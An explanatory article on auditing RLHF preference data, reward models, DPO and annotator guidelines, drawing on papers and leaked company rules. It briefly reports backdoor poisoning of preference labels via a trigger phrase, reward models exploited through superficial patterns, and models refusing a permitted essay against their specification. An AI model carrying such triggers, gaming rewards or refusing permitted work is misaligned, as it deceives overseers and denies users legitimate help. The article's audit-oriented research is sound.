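# Auditing preference data, reward signals and annotator guidelines in AI training

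## What lies between a person's judgement and a trained model's behaviour?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of the answers it gives. People make some of these judgements, and other models following written instructions now make many of the rest. An audit examines the instructions, the recorded judgements and the scores developers derive from them to find out whether training rewards what its designers intended.

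The best-known way of using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers learn a score from human judgements and then train the model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form. The method is attractive because most people find it far easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good answer, let alone a formula for quality. But several steps separate the judgement from the model's behaviour, and each can go wrong.

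### From instructions to a choice

Take an invented prompt. A user writes: "My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Is it ruined?" (A starter is the live culture that makes the bread rise. The smell usually means that the culture has run out of food, and regular feeding with flour and water cures it.)

Before anyone judges an answer to this prompt, the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fine-tuned model then produces two answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Answer A is three sentences long. It tells the user that the starter is hungry and advises feeding it twice a day for several days and discarding it only if mould or pink streaks appear. Answer B is four times as long. It opens with a compliment, has headings and bullet points, and advises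 the user to throw the starter away and buy a new one, to be safe.

An annotator, a person who rates or compares answers for training, reads both answers. The annotator works from guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Suppose these guidelines put correctness first and tone well below it. The annotator picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the label as a preference pair.

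The recorded label contains less information than the annotator's judgement. Some early projects asked annotators to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, the developers still reduced the rating to a binary label before training on it. The label "chosen" is also relative, so if both answers in a pair are wrong, it marks the less bad one.

### From choices to a score

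Training needs scores for far more answers than annotators could ever read, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

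Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If the reward model gives A 1.4 and B 0.8, the gap is 0.6 and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is about 65%. A gap of zero means 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. A reward of 1.4 therefore means little by itself, and an auditor has to compare answers to the same prompt.

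The developer fits the reward model by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the model scores A 0.6 higher than B in the sourdough pair, the loss is 0.44 if the annotator chose A and 1.04 if the annotator chose B. A wrong prediction therefore produces a higher loss and a larger correction. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

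This procedure doesn't record why someone chose one answer over another. A and B differ in correctness, length, layout, tone and caution, so a vote for A could equally reflect a preference for true answers or for short ones. Other pairs help separate these explanations, since in some of them the longer answer will be the correct one. But if two features occur together throughout the dataset, no number of labels can separate them. *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's *RLHF Book*, describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number". *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of models that act as judges, concludes that whoever trains a judge should specify which attributes take priority and how to settle trade-offs between them, as well as which answers win.

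### From a score to behaviour

The developer now turns to the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a way of producing answers. The policy generates fresh answers to the sourdough prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

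maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. It also preserves some variety, because a policy trained only to maximise reward might settle on one high-scoring answer.

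The choice of β also determines how much training magnifies a mild preference. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under the policy that best satisfies this objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. A reward gap of 0.6 therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.6/β). If the starting model found the two equally likely and β is 1, the odds become 1.8 to 1, which matches the annotators' 65%. If β is 0.1, they become about 400 to 1. Real training runs may stop well short of this optimum, but auditors check for small biases because a slight preference in the labels can become a near-universal one in the model's answers.

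Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution above so that the reward of an answer becomes β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. The developer can then train the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with the starting model as the baseline for both. Lambert counts Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and the open model Tülu 3 among the many models that have used DPO or a variant of it. An auditor has no standalone reward model to probe, but the preference pairs remain. Anyone who can compute answer probabilities under both the starting model and the trained one can also recover the implicit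 reward differences.

### Where the rewards come from now

Early recipes were fairly simple. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Current training uses a wider range of reward signals, meaning any scores that training pushes up.

Automatic checks supply many of the rewards used in training. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage that combines such checks with RLHF and routes each answer to the verifier or reward model for its type of task. A solution to a competitive programming problem earns 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. Some "verifiable" rewards are less mechanical. When NVIDIA trained a specialised reasoning version of the model, another language model checked the mathematics and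 science answers.

No test suite can settle the sourdough question. For prompts like it, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of supervision, preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a set of written scoring criteria for an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of an annotator. Here it might award points for naming the cause of the smell and explaining when to discard the starter. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that extending training to open-ended tasks in this way makes it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. A rubric is easier to inspect than a bare number, but *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) points out that once a rubric serves as the reward, the policy optimises it, faults included. In one of its medical examples, the rubric gave more credit to an unsupported inference than to an answer that kept to the evidence.

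Developers combine these signals partly because each has known weaknesses. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model of that name, describes combining fixed rules, reward models and AI judges. Its developers found that reward models were efficient but easier to exploit through superficial patterns, while AI judges were more robust but noisier. The AI judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each answer with a fixed reference and penalises length, because answers otherwise tend to get longer during training. Reward signals can also come from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

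A preference pair may not record any person's preference. According to Lambert, AI judges now label most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected answers from a much smaller model in the same family. The labels in these pairs record which model wrote each answer, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better.

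Rewarded habits can also turn up in the examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a model's odd habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured these mentions, but it also found many references to goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and filtered training data for such words. An auditor who looked only at the reward signal would have missed the references in the fine-tuning data.

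### What an audit compares

From here on, an audit means a comparison of what the designers intended, what the material rewards, and what the model learned. Guidelines, rubrics and public statements about how the model should behave provide evidence of what the designers intended. Labels and scores show what the material rewards, and the model's answers to new prompts show what it learned. In the sourdough case, the designers wanted correct and proportionate advice. The auditor examines which features of an answer raise its reward, and then what the finished model tells people about smelly starters.

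If the reward differs from what the developer intended, the objective is misspecified, and a model that follows it faithfully will do something unwanted. If the model's behaviour differs from what the reward favours, the model may have kept a behaviour from pretraining, or the training run may have been too short to remove it. Better guidelines will do little to fix this second kind of fault, because the labels didn't cause it.

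A model's behaviour often does not reveal its cause. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and they say the exact cause is unclear. They note that OpenAI had selected annotators for agreement with its researchers' judgements, which is a plausible contributor. Evidence about the intermediate steps has been scarce. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observed that people inside and outside the companies scrutinised finished models heavily, while developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

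### Four kinds of fault

If the finished model gives answer B and tells the owner of a healthy starter to throw it away, at least four faults could be responsible.

The instructions may be wrong. For example, the guidelines might require annotators to prefer the more cautious answer whenever food safety is in doubt. A conscientious annotator would then pick B, and every later step would work as designed. High agreement among annotators wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be applying the same bad rule. Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions a "second layer of arbitrary choice", after the choice of annotators, and in 2023 they knew of no public research on its effects.

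Even when the guidelines are sound, the labels may fail to measure what they should. An annotator who has never kept a starter, and who earns a fixed sum per comparison, may pick B because it sounds authoritative. The label then records the annotator's approval, and the reward model has no access to anything else. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

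A third possibility is that the reward model rewards a proxy feature, a property that tends to accompany what the designers want, in place of what they want. If annotators rightly prefer thorough answers, and thorough answers are usually long, the model may learn to reward length and score B above A, even though the annotator chose A in this pair. Besides length, Lambert mentions formatting habits and "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer has a disproportionate effect on the choice. Checking labels one by one will not find such a fault, because every label may be defensible and the fault lies in the pattern across many pairs.

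Finally, someone may have manipulated the data. An annotator with a stake in a company that sells dried starters could prefer every answer that recommends buying one. Deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning, and it can be much harder to notice than in this example. Casper and colleagues describe an annotator who prefers harmful answers only when the conversation contains a certain trigger phrase, so that the model behaves normally until somebody uses the phrase. In 2023 they considered it unclear whether such attacks on RLHF were feasible, but similar attacks on fine-tuning with example answers had already succeeded with very few poisoned examples.

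## What can the instructions given to annotators reveal?

Annotation guidelines are the earliest written evidence of what a developer wanted from its training data, and an auditor can read them without access to the model. But outsiders rarely see them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Public knowledge of the guidelines comes from a few samples, some leaked documents, and the general statements of intended behaviour that some companies now publish.

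### What guidelines contain

The best-known example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, which reproduces part of the company's labelling instructions. OpenAI defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with their task. It defined harm very broadly, to include psychological and social harm to people, damage to property and the environment, and harm to institutions necessary to human wellbeing. These instructions were for the final evaluation of the model's answers, so an auditor would have to find out separately whether the people producing training labels worked from the same text.

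In its *Example RLHF guidelines*, Mercor, a company that recruits annotators for AI developers, instructs annotators to write a prompt in their own field, rank the model's answers and explain the ranking in writing. They rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and must describe any trade-off they made between the three. A developer who adopts this order has decided that a useful but somewhat harmful answer can rank above a harmless one that is less useful. Mercor's definition of accuracy also requires an answer to include all relevant information, which may favour long answers when an annotator is unsure what is relevant.

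*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described leaked guides for contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. The contractors summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. OpenAI asks them to look for answers that are helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and to mark down flattery and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human-like. Auditors can use these summaries to help distinguish annotators who misread a request from those who understood it but preferred a different answer.

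Guidelines also need rules on refusal, which are often given as examples. In August 2025, Reuters described Meta's internal standards for its chatbots in a report that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards run to more than 200 pages and pair acceptable outputs with unacceptable ones. In one entry, a user asks for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, and the chatbot may deflect by producing a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

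Contractors who check other contractors' work may have separate instructions. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quoted a document for such reviewers on OpenAI projects. Reviewers must look for signs that a colleague used AI, but may not use detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or tell the colleague what raised their suspicion. Time limits are harder to find in written instructions, since a developer can impose them through pay or the labelling software. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, relaying a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, described people reviewing answers from Google's Bard chatbot at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that American data workers complained of time pressure, unclear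 evaluation metrics and inadequate training, among other things. An auditor should therefore ask for pay terms and task timings along with the guidelines.

Unlike annotator guidelines, the behaviour documents that companies publish, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, are written for general readers as well as for whoever supervises training. They are the best public evidence of how companies intend their models to behave, and developers also use them to produce training signals, usually with AI judges. They don't always rank their principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early account by Anthropic in which the model comparing two answers drew one principle from the constitution each time. If two principles conflict under such a scheme, the outcome depends on which one is drawn.

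### An audit of one conflict

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a developer's guidelines contain two clauses. Under clause 4 ("be helpful"), annotators should prefer the answer that does more to solve the user's problem. Under clause 9 ("avoid harm"), they should prefer the answer less likely to lead to injury. A user has a wasp nest under the eaves and asks how to get rid of it. Answer A explains how to apply insecticide dust at dusk, what to wear, and who should not attempt it. Answer B declines to give instructions and recommends a pest controller.

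The auditor first collects every version of the guidelines, including regional variants, appendices, training slides and answers to annotators' questions. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks calibrating the task, so the final text may not be the one annotators followed for the early labels. Such a request for documents can be broad. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), US senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft, redline and final version of Meta's standards, along with evaluator guidelines, known gaps and exceptions, and documents showing who changed the rules, when and why. In the wasp case, the auditor finds a March version and a June revision that adds the sentence "If in doubt, choose the safer answer" to clause 9. An email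 shows that a manager added it after a complaint about medical advice.

The auditor next compares each clause with the developer's stated intention. The developer has said publicly that its assistant should help adults with lawful everyday tasks, including risky ones, and be frank about the dangers. Clause 4 fits this. Clause 9 fits it less well, because it rewards low risk, whereas the developer promised frankness about risk. The June sentence has no basis in the public statement. The auditor also has to check whether any clause rewards each stated aim. No clause rewards a good warning, which is the main thing that distinguishes A from a reckless answer.

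The third task is to look for gaps and conflicts in the guidelines. Clauses 4 and 9 favour different answers to the wasp question, and the March version doesn't say which takes priority. The June sentence favours B when an annotator is in doubt, but doesn't explain what counts as doubt. The guidelines also have a gap, because neither clause covers what happens after a refusal, and a user who gets no instructions may climb a ladder with a can of petrol. Some gaps are harder to see because nobody thought of the criterion. Lambert's example is annotators' liking for agreement and flattery, which developers often don't think to address in the instructions.

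The auditor then tests hard cases, changing one fact at a time. The nest might be at ground level, the user might be allergic to stings, or the pest controller might have no appointments for a week. Ten people who have seen only the guidelines choose between the two answers in each version. If they split five to five, the wording is ambiguous. If nine pick B even for a ground-level nest and a user with a beekeeper's suit, the wording is clear enough, but it leads people to choose an answer the designers did not want.

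Finally, the auditor compares the guidelines with the labels by finding recorded pairs in which clause 4 favours one answer and clause 9 the other, and counting how often annotators followed each clause. Suppose they chose the more helpful answer in 124 of 200 such pairs from before June (62%) and 58 of 200 from after (29%). The new sentence is the most likely explanation for the drop, but the prompts or the annotators may have changed at the same time. A cleaner test would give the pairs from before June to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, each using a different version of the guidelines.

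The developer could fix this with fairly little effort by restricting the June sentence to medical questions, adding credit for accurate warnings, and relabeling the affected pairs. The same procedure works for a rubric given to an AI judge, where running the hard cases takes almost no effort.

### Stress tests of a published specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested more hard cases than a panel of people could manage. They started with 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty, that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write user requests that put each pair in tension. Further versions of each request leaned towards one value or the other. After removing near-duplicates, they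 had about 300,000 scenarios, which they gave to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

To measure disagreement, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve models, write a scale of possible answers for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it). An automated step then placed each model's answer on both scales. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

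Models from different companies might disagree only because the companies intended different behavior. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately examined five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. Three AI judges read the whole document and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. If the rules are clear and the five answers differ widely, at least one should pass, so a scenario in which all five fail suggests that the rules may leave no acceptable answer. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Across finer levels of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest.

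Some of these failures came from clauses that conflict, as clauses 4 and 9 do. OpenAI's principle "assume best intentions" favours answering a request that may well be legitimate research, while its safety restrictions favour refusing it. Other failures came from vague terms. Two models gave opposite advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the judges found that both broke the rule to keep an objective point of view. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a neutral answer existed.

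The stress test also found gaps in the specification. In one case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested lawful ways to stay safe. Every answer passed, so the specification gives an annotator no reason to prefer the better ones.

The judges also had trouble with the text. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed answer was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omission. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the specification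 and few from carelessness.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the researchers designed every scenario to force a trade-off. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one OpenAI model passed in about nine scenarios out of ten. All five models can also fail because of their training rather than the specification. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers judged a breach of the principle that no topic is off limits. In a similar example in the Model Spec, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The refusals therefore look more like a failure to follow the specification than a sign that it can't be followed, although the researchers also see a tension with its emphasis on factual accuracy. Disagreement is a good way to choose which clauses to read closely,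 but it doesn't replace reading them.

### Measuring annotators' discretion

The last step of the wasp audit, the comparison of labels with clauses, also has a general form. Buyl and colleagues borrow the legal idea of discretion, the room that a judge has when the law conflicts or runs out, and measure how much of it annotators have and how they use it. For each preference pair, they ask which answer each principle favours, if either. The pair then falls into one of three classes:

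- consensus, if at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other;
- conflict, if two principles favour different answers;
- indifference, if no principle favours either.

The researchers call an annotator's choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. When principles conflict, they measure the "supremacy" of one over another, which is the share of those conflicts in which the annotator sided with the first. In the wasp audit, the supremacy of helpfulness over harm avoidance fell from 0.62 to 0.29. The researchers combine all these pairwise results into a single ranking of principles, using a formula like the one behind chess ratings.

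Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets, the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. They used 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project, and GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. Where they agreed, the human label went against them in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data. In the Peking data, the figure was 14.4% for general preferences, 14.0% for judgements of safety and 20.0% for judgements of helpfulness. When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, none always prevailed, but annotators most often followed those against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty. Principles about being helpful and protecting free speech ranked low, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

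The 28.9% is better read as a measure of how far these annotators' choices differed from those GPT-4o made by applying one plausible set of principles. It doesn't show that more than a quarter of the Anthropic labels broke the rules, because the annotators had never seen these 21 principles. Anthropic had deliberately let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and people read those words differently. GPT-4o's verdicts may also be mistaken. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for its own preferences, it contradicted the consensus in under 1% of cases, but that mostly reflects its agreement with itself. A developer could get a more informative figure by running the same calculation with the clauses it actually gave its annotators and having people check a sample of the verdicts.

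### What leaked instructions have shown

Leaked guidelines have revealed faults that are visible without statistical analysis. Meta's standards allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing a child as sexually desirable, but the clause that Reuters quoted mentioned only children under 13. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The reviewers had evidently not checked these clauses against what Meta would be willing to say in public.

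Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. He also said its enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to release the new version. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* later relayed a Business Insider report on updated guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots.

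This document is more clearly linked to training than most leaks are, because it defines what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when "building and training" Meta's products. But Reuters did not trace any label or any chatbot's behaviour to a particular clause. Meta's staff also wrote that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable outputs. An annotator could mark a reply as acceptable under the standards and still prefer a different one, so the effect on a reward model would depend on how Meta turned these judgements into training data.

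Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a December 2024 TechCrunch report about a changed rule for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models. Under the old guidelines, they were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

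Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the new wording need not make Gemini less accurate, since raters assess only what they understand. It also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. The report therefore does not establish any effect on training. The note still matters for measurement, because analysts can use it to set aside a layperson's view of a medical answer if Google stores it with the rating. Without the note, they may mistake a good score for formatting for evidence that the medical content is sound.

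In the Project Lily guides, OpenAI told contractors to escalate tasks containing personal information or potential safety concerns. Cox found that real users' prompts could include both the conversation and a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user. OpenAI said that it first runs conversations through a filter for personal details, and acknowledged that some get through. An auditor of training data would want to know whether escalated tasks ever return to the dataset. If they don't, the most sensitive conversations will be missing from it, and the model will get less guidance on them. Cox's reporting shows that OpenAI uses the ratings to improve ChatGPT's answers, but not whether the escalation rule affected any model.

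Some leaked or published instructions are meant for the model rather than for annotators. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated the public instructions for its chatbot Grok in July 2025, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", after which Grok made antisemitic posts. Grok received these instructions while it was running, so they could change its answers without new training, and they are not evidence of what xAI asked its annotators to reward.

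The software developer Willison (2025) called internal documents like Meta's "some of the best documentation out there" on what behavior to expect from such systems. That is fair in the sense that little else is public.

### From the written rule to the trained model

Guidelines are evidence of what a developer asked for, but annotators may not follow them. Cox reported in September 2026 that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, which is banned in that work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A person who had trained models for various AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random, or sometimes picking the worst one on purpose, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language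 models for the work, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it removes anyone it confirms broke the rule. These anonymous accounts don't establish how common misconduct is, but they show why an auditor can't infer the labels from the guidelines, however well written. Even when annotators work honestly, two datasets collected under the same instruction can contain different prompts and answers, so models trained on them can learn different things.

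A model may also fail to learn the priorities implied by the labels. Buyl and colleagues compared the ranking of principles implied by the human labels in the Anthropic data with the rankings implied by models trained on them. They measured the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order. For two reward models trained on the labels, the share was 14% and 21%. For two language models then trained with these reward models, it rose from 69% to 71% and from 39% to 44%, so reinforcement learning brought neither closer to the annotators' priorities. The researchers tested the language models by prompting each one to choose between two answers, and these choices can differ from what a model writes for users.

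## Do the recorded choices reflect what people prefer?

The Bradley-Terry formula treats each label as a noisy reading of a preference that the annotator already had. An annotator who compares two replies to "Hello" may have no preference but must still choose, and the developer stores that choice in the same form as every other label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels measure preferences at all before looking for better ways to combine the labels.

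One classification divides preference labels into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and replies only because an answer is required. The term comes from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording can alter it. A measurement artefact arises from the task itself, for example when an annotator misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled.

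Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences, treat constructed ones with caution, and exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. They would address artefacts by improving the task or the screening of annotators. They accept that many comparisons probably record stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

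### Testing the labels

An auditor can't tell from a single label which kind it is, so they have to ask again under slightly different conditions. In the sourdough question, for example, answer A is short and correct, and answer B is long and overcautious.

The simplest test is to show the same annotator the same pair a week later. If the choices match only about half the time over many repeats, they are no more stable than coin tosses and are probably non-attitudes. The auditor can also reword the question ("My starter smells of acetone. Should I bin it?"). An annotator who switches from A to B probably constructed the preference. The auditor can also swap the order of the answers to detect a common shortcut. Someone who picks the left-hand answer both times has not really compared them.

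An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" could pick B every time and pass all these tests. To detect this, the auditor compares groups, such as experienced bakers and beginners, and looks for questions where their answers differ even though they agree on the others. The auditor can then interview annotators to find out why. If the groups understand "helpful" differently, the guidelines need a clearer definition. If they understand it the same way and still disagree, they have different preferences, which a single average would hide.

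Basic consistency checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but gives only a rough score for anyone else. With 20 repeats, a person who would match their earlier choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score between 60% and 95%.

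Written explanations, which some guidelines require, are a poor substitute for these tests. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Immediately after four of each person's 20 choices, Wu presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected an answer which stated that Lucifer is a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

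Wu takes this as evidence that the preferences themselves are unstable. But the swap came after the choice, and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored the original choice correctly, so the experiment casts more doubt on the explanations than on the labels. Wu's more direct evidence about the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

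### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets don't allow these tests, because annotators rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that do, both with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of items that had nearly the same meaning and were rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

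By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs the researchers included. It rose to 55% in a robustness check that used a much larger pool.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. An answer that only repeated the user's words received 47 and then 1, presumably because the annotator had not read it properly the first time.

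These proportions cover only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. They also depend on the researchers' view of what anyone could plausibly care about. The ratings of the greeting, for instance, might come from confusion about the scale. Someone could rate a good but trivial reply 100 one day because it has no faults, and 50 the next because it is ordinary. Choosing between two answers would avoid that problem, so these results may not fully apply to preference pairs.

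PluriHarms compared annotators' harm ratings within pairs of prompts. In three pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but annotators rated it at least 15 points less harmful than the milder one in 7.9% of cases. The evidence comes from only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

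### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to study the effect on overall judgements. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in randomly chosen sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the annotator judges similar prompts similarly.

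The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. The researchers also simulated small annotation teams by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement for 18.6% of prompts.

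The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes them as the shift caused by removal. The average of all annotators lies midway between the halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points. The appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when the teams came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, but it doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%.

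Removing inconsistent annotators could correct the data or discard a minority's views. The second outcome is a risk here because the less consistent annotators were also more lenient (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistent annotators don't form an identifiable group. Age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between annotators, although an analysis of 97 people could have missed small effects. The researchers acknowledge that filtering may discard valid information. They suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight as a milder alternative, and they advise developers to review cases before excluding anyone. They leave open whether either approach produces a better reward model.

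That answer addresses demographic groups reasonably well, but minority opinions less so. The measure may also favour strict annotators. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about drugs at 95, while another gives 5 to a question about the signs of an overdose and 95 to a request for a recipe. The second annotator is more discerning, but their ratings vary far more within the theme. Consistency on exact repeats is a fairer basis for removal, because a person with an unusual view can repeat it as reliably as anyone else.

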